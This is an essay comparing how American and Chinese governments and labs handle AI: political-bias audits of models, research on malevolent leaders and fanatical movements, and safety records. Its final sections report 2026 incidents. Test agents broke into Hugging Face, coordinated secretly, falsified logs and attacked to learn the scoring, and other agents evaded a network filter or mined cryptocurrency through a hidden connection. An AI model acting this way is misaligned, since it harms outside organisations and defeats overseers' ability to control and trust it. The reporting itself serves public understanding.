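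CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a larger set of questions. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These figures cannot be compared with the earlier ones because the questions had changed. NIST's May 2026 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers only capability and cost, and puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier.

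The DeepSeek evaluation also covered security. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. This is evidence of how well the developers protect their models from misuse, not of the politics they build into them.

CAISI, which compares American and Chinese models, is part of the US government. President Trump's AI plan instructs it to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" when he announced the DeepSeek results. The findings NIST published include no matching score for how often American models repeat the US government's claims.

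However, testers in other countries have found the same tendency in Chinese models. The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. Those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 per cent of cases, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). *Guided Intelligence*, by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, covers models linked to ten Chinese companies and describes both censorship and subtler attempts to guide users' views on religion and culture.

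### One subject in two languages

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 17 models in Chinese and English on questions like whether self-governing Taiwan, which Beijing claims, is a sovereign country. Each model gets a score out of ten in each language and loses points for answers that follow Beijing's position.

| Model | Score in Chinese | Score in English |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
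| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |

GPT-5.2, an American model, gives passing answers in both Chinese and English, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, passes half the time in Chinese and only one time in ten in English.

The study attributes the lower English scores to Chinese developers deliberately training their models to promote Beijing's view to foreigners. Ten questions are far too few to show this. Qwen's and Kimi's scores each differ by only one point between languages, and even DeepSeek's difference would arise by chance about one time in seven if language had no effect.

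Most other tests point to the opposite conclusion. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), all 11 models, including the American ones, took positions closer to China's on US–China disputes when asked in Mandarin than when asked in English. Switching from English to Portuguese had only about a seventh of the effect, so most of the effect came from something specific to Mandarin.

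Ozerov (2026) reports similar results in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, the most recent of these comparisons. His company, Vals AI, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in English, Russian, Spanish and two forms of written Chinese. It scored answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable). Most models were more favourable in Simplified Chinese, the form used on the mainland, and language affected the Chinese models much more than the American ones.

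A few tests found that the language of the prompt had little or no effect. *Controlling information in the age of AI* found that three Chinese chatbots gave almost identical answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese to more than 100 prompts. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) had models judge disputes between countries and found that translating the prompts into Chinese, French or Russian made only a marginal difference. Chinese prompts probably still tend to produce answers more favourable to Beijing. Anyone who tests a model in only one language could easily misjudge how it behaves in another.

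### How one state's propaganda reaches another's models

American developers do not have to follow Chinese censorship rules, yet their models' answers still change with the language. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, trace this to training data. They searched CulturaX, a public collection of web pages used to train models, for text from articles that the Chinese state had written or selected. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with those articles, 41 times the number that come from Chinese Wikipedia.

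The researchers then trained an American model, Llama 2 13B, on additional state-scripted articles. After only 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model produced an answer describing China as an autocracy, while a version with much more of this training produced a denial that cited the party's idea of "people's democracy".

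The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared the models' answers in the two languages. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 88 per cent of pairs for Claude Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o. If language made no difference, the figure should be about 50 per cent. These tests date from 2023 and 2024, but Messing, one of the researchers, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the older ones did.

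*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) instead attributes the geopolitical slant mainly to post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model how to respond to users. It compares seven families of models before and after that stage. Five of the seven became more favourable to China when used in Chinese, which could easily be chance. Both explanations may be partly right, since developers can strengthen or suppress what a model has learned from its data. If Waight and colleagues are even partly right, a government that censors its own press also influences models it cannot regulate.

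### American slants and shared habits

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which rules on free-speech disputes at Meta, asked ten models, nearly all of them American, for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict political speech, such as China and Saudi Arabia, and 14 per cent of requests about freer countries.

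Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did the same. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for critical material about any country, so American developers can avoid this uneven treatment.

The board also asked the models whether people should support or protest against particular governments. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments, often citing democratic values. But they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, usually because it could be dangerous or illegal. That advice may be sensible for someone living there, but it makes less sense for the board's testers, who were using the models from Australia.

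Western models have slants on domestic politics as well. *Large Means Left* (2025) tested them on statements from a German voting guide and found that they agreed more with left-leaning parties. An owner can also change a model's politics directly, as Musk seems to have done with Grok. Lijffijt and De Bie (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. They found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly suited to each developer's home audience.

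The models do not divide by country in how readily they recommend force. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crisis scenarios and compared the responses they chose. DeepSeek recommended escalation about as readily as the Chinese model Qwen2 and the American models Gemini and Llama 8B, and significantly more readily than GPT-4o. A model's advice on when to fight could matter more to foreigners than its answers about Chinese history.

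### From today's models to more capable ones

These tests are good evidence that a state's rules can change the answers its companies' models give, but the control is far from complete. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese model, whether China violates human rights, it answered "Yes" and described the evidence. He also found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse political questions and more often endorse the official position. Counting refusals would therefore miss much of their slant.

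Outsiders may be able to remove some of the censorship too. The American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that there was. CTGT sells custom models, so it has an interest in showing that the method works. Even if it does, it doesn't help people who have to use whatever model their government provides.

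The tests are much weaker evidence of the values of a far more capable system. They mostly measure a model's statements about politics, not what it would do if it had power, and even those statements change with the setting. Ozerov found that some models became more favourable to China if he told them they were working for a company there. When he ran Chinese models as coding agents, they usually became less favourable. A model whose politics change with its supposed employer may have no firm political aims to measure. A future developer could also train a system quite differently, so today's answers are better evidence of what the Chinese government wants from AI than of the aims of its future AI.

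DeepSeek's missing keywords don't show that censorship makes a model deceptive in general, because a model could learn to avoid Tiananmen Square and still be honest about medicine or its own mistakes. Researchers could test for a broader effect by taking two copies of one model, training one to censor politics, and comparing how often each misleads people about unrelated subjects, but none of these audits did so.

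## Dangerous leaders and fanatical movements

An AI system that follows orders could be very dangerous if the wrong person controlled it, even if its answers to political questions were perfectly balanced. Much of the fear of authoritarian control comes from imagining that person as someone like Stalin or Hitler. Authoritarian rule could make such harm more likely if cruel or reckless people reach the top more often, if power makes rulers worse, or if one person can do more harm once in charge. The evidence for the last of these is the strongest, though it concerns economic growth rather than cruelty.

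### Malevolent traits

Psychologists who study malevolence usually look at four traits. Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's suffering. Psychopathy combines a lack of empathy and guilt with boldness and impulsiveness. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration. Machiavellianism is a habit of manipulating people with little regard for morality. People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others.

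All four traits are matters of degree. Many people flatter their boss or enjoy a rival's embarrassment, but very few would kill a friend to protect their position. According to *What is malevolence?*, an essay on defining and measuring these traits, psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder each affect at least 2 per cent of the population, though the cut-offs for both are fairly arbitrary. At that rate, about four of the world's 190 or so heads of government would have psychopathy even if it were no more common among them than in the general population.

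Most tests are interviews or questionnaires, so a clever person can cheat by lying. The standard checklist for psychopathy also mixes items about cruelty, manipulation and lack of guilt with items about impulsiveness, anger and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that the most dangerous people are cruel but patient, because they can plan for years and hide what they are like. Psychologists know little about such people, since much of the research on psychopathy uses prisoners, who were often too reckless to avoid getting caught.

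### The argument from Stalin to AI

Althaus and Baumann start with three dictators who they think had these traits to an extreme degree. Stalin turned on old comrades and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Mao enjoyed watching torture. Hitler had a film made of the executions of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944, and Albert Speer, his armaments minister, said Hitler loved it. All three were deeply involved in some of the worst atrocities in history.

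People with malevolent traits often crave power, and some are good at getting it. Althaus and Baumann argue that advanced AI would greatly increase the harm such a person could do. A reckless leader would be more likely to ignore signs that an AI system was misaligned. A leader who readily made threats and disliked compromise would be more likely to turn a dispute between AI powers into a catastrophe. In the worst case, a sadist with obedient AI and a greatly extended life could rule the world permanently and without restraint.

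The historical evidence for this argument has weaknesses. Historians look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did terrible things, as Althaus and Baumann admit, and may miss the same signs in leaders who did little harm. Some of the evidence on Mao comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many China specialists consider unreliable. Instability and extreme ideologies could also explain much of the killing. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent leaders increase broader dangers, such as war and corruption, "fairly weak".

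They also cite relatively benign autocrats, including Mikhail Gorbachev, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Juan Carlos I, who inherited General Franco's powers in Spain and helped end the dictatorship. So the argument supports keeping malevolent people away from advanced AI in any country. It favours democracy only if democracies are better at excluding or restraining such people.

### Who reaches the top

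Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, compared 157 candidates in 81 elections held around the world between June 2016 and July 2019. They picked out 14 whom observers often described as having autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi. More than 1,800 scholars of elections rated the candidates' personalities, with about six scholars for each candidate. The questionnaire had only two questions per trait and left out sadism. These are the average scores, from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high):

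| | The 14 strongmen | Other right-wing candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

The strongmen score higher on all three traits. Their lead over other right-wing candidates is smaller, and for Machiavellianism it falls just short of significance at the 5 per cent level.

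The main weakness is that the scholars knew whom they were rating. Few had met the candidates, so they probably inferred personality from political conduct. A scholar who has watched a president threaten journalists is likely to call him callous, but such threats are also part of why he is classed as a strongman. The personality ratings and the strongman label may therefore describe the same behaviour. The scholars also leaned slightly to the left on average, and all 14 strongmen were on the right.

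Nai and Maier (2019), in *Can anyone be objective about Donald Trump?*, tested this kind of rating and found that students and experts described the same politicians similarly. The scores are therefore less likely to reflect the quirks of a few professors. This agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because students and professors follow the same news.

Even if the ratings are right, they are weak evidence on whether authoritarian systems select worse people, because all 14 strongmen stood in elections and the data exclude China, North Korea and Venezuela. The study is better evidence that voters sometimes choose such leaders. Narcissism had the highest average score of the eight traits in the study, and Emmanuel Macron scored above 3.5 on it, as did Putin and Trump.

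Experts have also rated the personalities of American presidents, and some of these traits seem to have helped the presidents. According to studies that Nai and Toros summarise, bolder presidents handled crises and Congress better, and more narcissistic ones were stronger leaders and more willing to take risks. But narcissistic and psychopathic presidents were also more likely to tolerate unethical behaviour by their subordinates. Althaus and Baumann cite another study, which found that more altruistic presidents were less likely to use military force, so a president's character may matter a good deal to foreigners. Hindsight is a problem for all these results, since an expert may call a president selfish because he started a war.

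Historical cases don't settle which system selects better leaders. Hitler became chancellor after his party had won more seats than any other in free elections. Stalin rose through the party's administration, and Mao through a civil war. Senior members of a ruling party have one advantage over voters because they have worked with the candidates for decades, but they may not use what they know. In January 1923 Lenin advised the Soviet party to remove Stalin as general secretary because he was too rude, and its other leaders let him stay.

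### What power does to people

A leader may also become worse in office. Experiments can separate this effect from any tendency for worse people to gain power, because researchers assign power at random. In 2015, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues put participants in charge of dividing money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could pay themselves more by choosing options that reduced the group's total. Those with more followers and more freedom in how to divide the money did this more often. People who had scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but power affected them too.

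In a more encouraging 2012 experiment by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, power seems to have strengthened whatever character people already had. The researchers asked some students to write about a time when they had power and others to write about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool, which would run out if everyone took too much. Those who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points on average. Among those who had written about power, people who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, and people who cared a lot took about 5.5.

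The two experiments had conflicting results on whether good character protects people from being corrupted by power. Neither closely resembled ruling a country, since the stakes were small, the power lasted minutes or weeks, and nobody could imprison a critic. The results give some reason to think that power corrupts, but they do not provide an estimate of how much worse a dictator becomes after 20 years.

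If power corrupts, democracy has an advantage, since elected leaders hold office for about half as long as autocrats and hear more criticism. An American president normally has to leave after eight years, while Mao ruled China for 27 and was surrounded for much of that time by people afraid to contradict him.

### How much one leader can do

Comparing a country's economy before and after a leader leaves is an unreliable way to measure his influence, because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly, and growth might have changed anyway. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. Such deaths are unlikely to depend on the economy, and the paper confirms that growth did not predict them.

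For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before it with average growth in the five years after it. These averages always differ somewhat by chance, so they calculated how much they should vary if leaders made no difference. The ratio of the actual variance to this expected variance is J. If leaders don't matter, J should be about 1, and if they do, it should be higher. Jones and Olken found a J of 1.31. Their formula for turning this into an effect on growth simplifies to

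effect = s × √((J − 1) / 5)

where s is how much growth normally varies from year to year, about 6 percentage points in these countries, and 5 is the number of years in each average. The effect is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. This is the difference between an average leader and one who is one standard deviation better, which means better than about five-sixths of all leaders. The formula assumes that a leader's quality tells us nothing about his successor's. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger.

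For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which gives an effect of 2.1 points a year. Replacing an average autocrat with a good one would therefore make a country roughly 20 per cent richer in about nine years. Acemoglu and his co-authors estimate that democracy takes 25 years to achieve about the same gain. For the 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.00, so there was no sign of an effect.

The contrast between autocrats and democrats is less certain than these two figures suggest. By a rough calculation from them, if leaders mattered equally in both systems, chance would still produce a gap this large in the same direction about one time in eight. There is still good reason to believe the contrast, because courts, legislatures and rival parties exist partly to limit what one person can do.

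Parties also seem to limit autocrats. Jones and Olken found that leaders had a strong effect on growth in autocracies without political parties and no detectable effect in autocracies with them. This is the most relevant result for China, but it rests on nine leaders' deaths in one group and 15 in the other. Mao's rule is another reason not to rely on it. He led one of the most disciplined parties in the world, yet growth per person averaged 1.7 per cent a year under him and 5.9 per cent after he died.

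On average, growth hardly changed when an autocrat died, as some successors were better and others were worse. The study shows that growth depends more on who the leader is in a country with few checks, not that autocrats are bad for growth. Jones and Olken point out that a democracy might have stopped Samora Machel of Mozambique, under whom the economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year, but might also have held back Lee Kuan Yew or Deng Xiaoping.

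Gambling on an autocrat is much worse if nobody can undo his policies. Mozambique's economy began to grow again after Machel died in a plane crash in 1986. A ruler who used AI to make his policies permanent would remove that chance of recovery. A good ruler could also make his policies permanent, but a country that already does fairly well has more to lose from a ruler like Stalin than to gain from one like Lee Kuan Yew.

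Economic growth is a poor measure of the harms that people fear most from whoever wins control of advanced AI. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are so rare that they could easily have missed one. *Nuclear psychopathy?* (2025), which uses expert ratings of Cold War leaders, describes psychopathic traits in international politics as underexamined. The best evidence on cruelty at home may still be the steep fall in killing after Stalin and Mao died, which suggests that each man's decisions accounted for much of the killing.

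We also can't use the study to predict how a particular leader would behave. *Leader Value Added*, a later paper on the same subject, notes that the study shows that leaders matter in general but gives little information about what any one of them contributed.

### Movements that outlive their leaders

Even Stalin needed many people to arrest, guard and shoot his victims. In *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and co-authors therefore focus more on movements than on individuals. They call people fanatical if they are absolutely certain of a doctrine or leader, divide humanity into good people and evil enemies, and accept any amount of violence in the struggle between them. The worst cases need all three traits. A Nazi who remained open to evidence might have changed his mind, and people who hate but won't use violence do much less damage.

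Many leaders of fanatical movements were extreme narcissists, but their followers were often ordinary people looking for meaning or going along with the group. Removing one cruel leader is therefore less of a solution, because the movement may already have thousands of people ready to replace him and could train an AI system to treat the movement's beliefs as certain.

Althaus and co-authors counted 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, and 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 per cent. They consider fanaticism one of the most important causes of eight of those ten. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule of the Congo, where the main motive was greed.

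The count of eight depends on some debatable choices. The list includes only intentional killing, so it leaves out famines that the essay treats as accidental, and it counts the Second World War as three separate atrocities. Calling fanaticism an important cause is also a much weaker claim than saying that the killing would not have happened without it. The essay makes the stronger claim only for some cases, such as the Holocaust and Stalin's Great Purge. The claim is convincing for those cases, since neither made the state that carried it out safer or richer.

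One reader objected that the Mongol conquests and Western colonialism had less to do with fanaticism than with unequal power, because stronger peoples attacked weaker ones when they could. If so, any winner of the AI race would be dangerous, since no state has ever had an advantage like the one Amodei describes. The reply was that the United States had an enormous advantage between about 1990 and 2015, yet the period was unusually peaceful, so the values of the strongest power must matter. This reply has some force, but Russia and China had nuclear weapons throughout that period, and American power over them never came close to a decisive strategic advantage.

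Liberal states have also killed for ideology, or helped others to do it. The United States helped the Indonesian army in 1965 because it saw communism as an evil that justified almost any ally. A fair comparison has to judge each system by what its governments did, including abroad. Otherwise a defender of liberalism can dismiss the American role as fanatical anti-communism that betrayed liberal principles, just as easily as a communist can say that Stalin betrayed communism.

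On that basis liberal democracies still have a much better record at home, where they have hardly ever committed mass murder against their own citizens. One likely reason is that fanatics need to silence people who doubt them, and courts and a free press make this difficult. But democracy does not prevent fanatical beliefs. The essay's survey found some support for eternal punishment among people in democracies too. A fanatical movement can also win an election and then end free elections, as the Nazis did.

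Many authoritarian states are not fanatical. Singapore's rulers have been pragmatic. China's Communist Party has an official doctrine and punishes people who challenge it, but it trades with governments it dislikes, and many of its roughly 100 million members joined to help their careers. The party is much less fanatical than it was under Mao, but it is harder to say whether it would stay that way with no foreign rivals left.

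If automated police replaced many of a ruler's followers, his character would matter even more than Hitler's or Stalin's did, and a small group of fanatics could do what once took millions of people.

### Parties, presidents and founders

The danger from an authoritarian winner therefore depends heavily on who makes its decisions. If several party leaders share power, a cruel or reckless one needs the consent of the others, who have reason to fear him. Chinese leaders after Mao tried to share power for this reason. Xi Jinping has reversed much of that, so a China that won control of AI under him would be closer to personalist rule than China was 20 years ago.

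The case that democracies restrain bad leaders is stronger than the case that they choose better ones. Elections seem to reward narcissism, and charm can hide worse traits from voters who never meet the candidate. If a president could use AI to get around the usual checks, his character could matter almost as much as a dictator's does.

A company founder whom no board can remove could face fewer checks than either a president or a party leader. Business may also favour some of the same traits as politics. Nai and Toros cite a study of more than 300 office workers that found substantially more psychopathy at senior levels, and another that linked narcissism in chief executives to bolder takeovers. Unlike a dictator, a founder today has no police and must obey the law. These are large differences, but they would matter less if his company's AI became more powerful than the government meant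 to regulate it.

One commenter on the fanaticism essay argues that if an American company built superintelligence, its chief executive or board would decide what it did, and the United States would no longer be a liberal democracy. He thinks this is the default outcome of an American victory. He adds that the government might take some control before the AI could help the company prevent it. But this would help only if several institutions shared that control, because otherwise it would pass from a founder to a president.

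Althaus and Baumann would like better tests for malevolent traits, perhaps based on reports from former colleagues, so that companies and governments could screen candidates for powerful positions. Such a test could be useful where a board or legislature is free to reject a candidate who fails, but a dictator would be more likely to use it on his rivals.

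## Which system has handled AI danger better so far

Even a kind and sensible leader could lose control of an AI system or blunder into a war over one. A country's system of government affects these dangers only through how carefully its companies and officials build AI and how they respond when something goes wrong. The record so far covers only a few years in the United States and China.

### Would a frightened party be careful?

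Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leaders, thinks the Communist Party's obsession with keeping power would make it cautious about AI. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the party is very afraid that someone, perhaps one of its own members, will use AI to usurp its power. He cited a Davos speech in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier he expects to oversee AI, said China could not go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expects the party to place people in every agency and company that uses advanced AI and give them the power to stop it. He is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such people, because every major Chinese internet company does.

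This argument does not require the party to care about humanity, because a misaligned AI that seized power in China would take that power from the party. An American company has a weaker reason to be careful, since it can profit from a risky model while everyone else bears most of the risk.

But in Shih's example, the staff would shut down an AI because it spreads material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors can remove it. People watching for that might miss a misaligned system that repeated party doctrine perfectly while copying itself to other computers. Shih also expects the party to invest heavily in AI. The party may be least cautious about weapons. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than its enemies.

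### Chernobyl, SARS and COVID-19

The usual reply to Shih is that officials in authoritarian states hide bad news, so the people who could stop a dangerous system may not hear about it in time.

Soviet officials had warnings before the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had partly melted in 1975, and tests in Lithuania in 1983 showed that inserting the control rods to shut down such a reactor could briefly increase its power. Officials kept the 1975 accident secret and never properly warned Chernobyl's operators about the flaw, which contributed to the explosion. They evacuated the nearest town after about 36 hours, but told the rest of the country nothing until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout.

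Democracies have hidden nuclear accidents too, though less completely. After a fire at Britain's Windscale reactor in 1957, the government banned the sale of local milk within days, so the public knew there was a danger. But Prime Minister Harold Macmillan withheld the full official report, which stayed secret for 30 years.

China hid much of the SARS epidemic. The disease appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, and the government first reported it to the World Health Organization the following February. In April a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the health minister admitted. The party dismissed the minister and the city's mayor, and Beijing's official count jumped from 37 to more than 300. China contained the disease by the summer.

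After SARS, China built an electronic system so that hospitals could report outbreaks directly to the capital, but a similar delay occurred with COVID-19. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. The Associated Press later reported that national officials privately recognised on 14 January that a pandemic was likely, then waited six days to warn the public. Three days later, they locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million people. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that acting one week earlier would have cut China's cases by 66 per cent, and three weeks earlier by 95 per cent.

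In all three cases officials hid the danger when it was easiest to contain, which is good evidence for the reply to Shih. But these are famous failures, and we hear less about accidents that officials reported promptly. The Chinese government also acted forcefully once its leaders accepted there was a problem. Americans could read about Wuhan's lockdown in January 2020, yet their government made poor use of the following month. President Trump told journalist Bob Woodward in March that he liked to play the virus down, and more than a million Americans eventually died.

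### How careful Chinese laboratories are

Anthropic cites a 2025 count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. None had disclosed tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A laboratory can test its models without publishing the results, but outsiders then cannot check.

Promises have not helped much either. Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a set of safety commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). But DeepSeek did not join the second round, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that no Chinese company had fulfilled the separate commitments some had made at a summit in Seoul. Compliance outside China was patchy too. One exception in China is the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, which has published a plan for managing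 extreme risks and the results of its own tests.

There are signs of improvement in 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, publishes regular briefs called *AI Safety in China*. Recent ones cover a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Kimi for hacking. But in tests published in May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

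The government tests models as well. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Its tests have found high risks, but most of the published results don't name the models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Users therefore can't tell from most of them which models are dangerous, though officials may know.

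Chinese developers also often publish their models' weights, which lets other people run copies. This is a serious problem for Shih's argument, because the developer can't shut down a copy that someone else has downloaded. In a safety framework, the Chinese government warned that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Even so, it has generally supported the release of open models.

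### Caution or some other aim?

Several Chinese policies might look like evidence that the party is slowing AI down out of fear, but most of them have other aims.

The emergency rules show some concern about AI itself. National emergency plans have mentioned AI safety since early 2025, and a 2025 standard covers how to respond to AI emergencies, though it says little about the most extreme risks. In October 2025 China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law that promises better risk monitoring but gives companies no new duties, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in November 2025. By September 2026 China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control and biological risks, so official concern seems to be growing.

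The registration rules mainly serve censorship, since the required tests mostly check for forbidden opinions. New rules from April 2026 look more like general caution. They require universities and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects.

China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips has slowed its own laboratories. The United States had approved purchases by about ten Chinese companies by May 2026, according to Fudan University, but Beijing has discouraged companies from buying them, most likely to protect Chinese chipmakers and depend less on America. Beijing is unlikely to be trying to restrain AI, since it is spending so much on producing its own chips.

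Chinese courts have also ruled that a company cannot dismiss workers simply because AI can do their jobs. In one Hangzhou case, a technology company automated a man's work, tried to cut his pay, and dismissed him when he refused. Such rulings make automation less profitable and may slow its spread. They protect jobs and social stability, but a company could obey them and still build a model that nobody could control.

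### The American incidents of 2026

American companies have made more detailed safety promises, but they can change those promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) calls Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed, but says companies' frameworks in general have "weak teeth".

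The danger became much less hypothetical that summer. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents also falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

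On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured hacking tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

Both companies then stopped some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

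These pauses were expensive, and they are better evidence of caution than anything in the Chinese record. But the companies themselves decided when to pause and resume. OpenAI began releasing an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, two days after putting it in the company's highest category of hacking danger. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

The federal government did much less. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed it was investigating the leading laboratories, and a senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The White House's main response was the voluntary accord of 29 September. In November Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he added that "we have to be careful". Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development, but no federal law has followed.

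### What disclosure contributed

The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the company itself, not from journalists. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. By 26 August, OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood had all published reports. The public had a detailed account within about six weeks, whereas it took 12 to 15 years to get proof of the FBI's and NSA's secret programmes.

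Freedom to speak helped in other ways. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and in October former employees of AI labs testified to New York's city council. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. In China, someone with similar worries would be much safer raising them privately with the party, but would then depend on it to listen.

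Even so, Americans relied heavily on companies to report on themselves. Anthropic made its announcement more than three months after the earliest of its incidents. A company under more financial pressure, or one whose victims hadn't noticed, might have said nothing.

Chinese researchers sometimes disclose incidents too. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team linked to Alibaba, reported that during training an agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. This weakens the claim that Chinese laboratories hide everything. But publishing a technical curiosity is less risky for researchers than announcing that their company's agents have broken into a government database.

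### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has a consistent record on AI diplomacy. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former American official recalls that Beijing at first had no interest in discussing AI risks with the Biden administration, and that the Trump administration initially dismissed AI safety entirely. When the two countries met in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

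There were no further official talks on AI safety for two years. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume them. In September they also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent a war. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese power company, Beijing might have thought the American government had sent them.

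The channel will need rules that neither side has announced. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what counts as an incident and who will be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. California already requires such reports, but federal law does not.

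Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting included this. The two governments scheduled another round of talks for 27 November.

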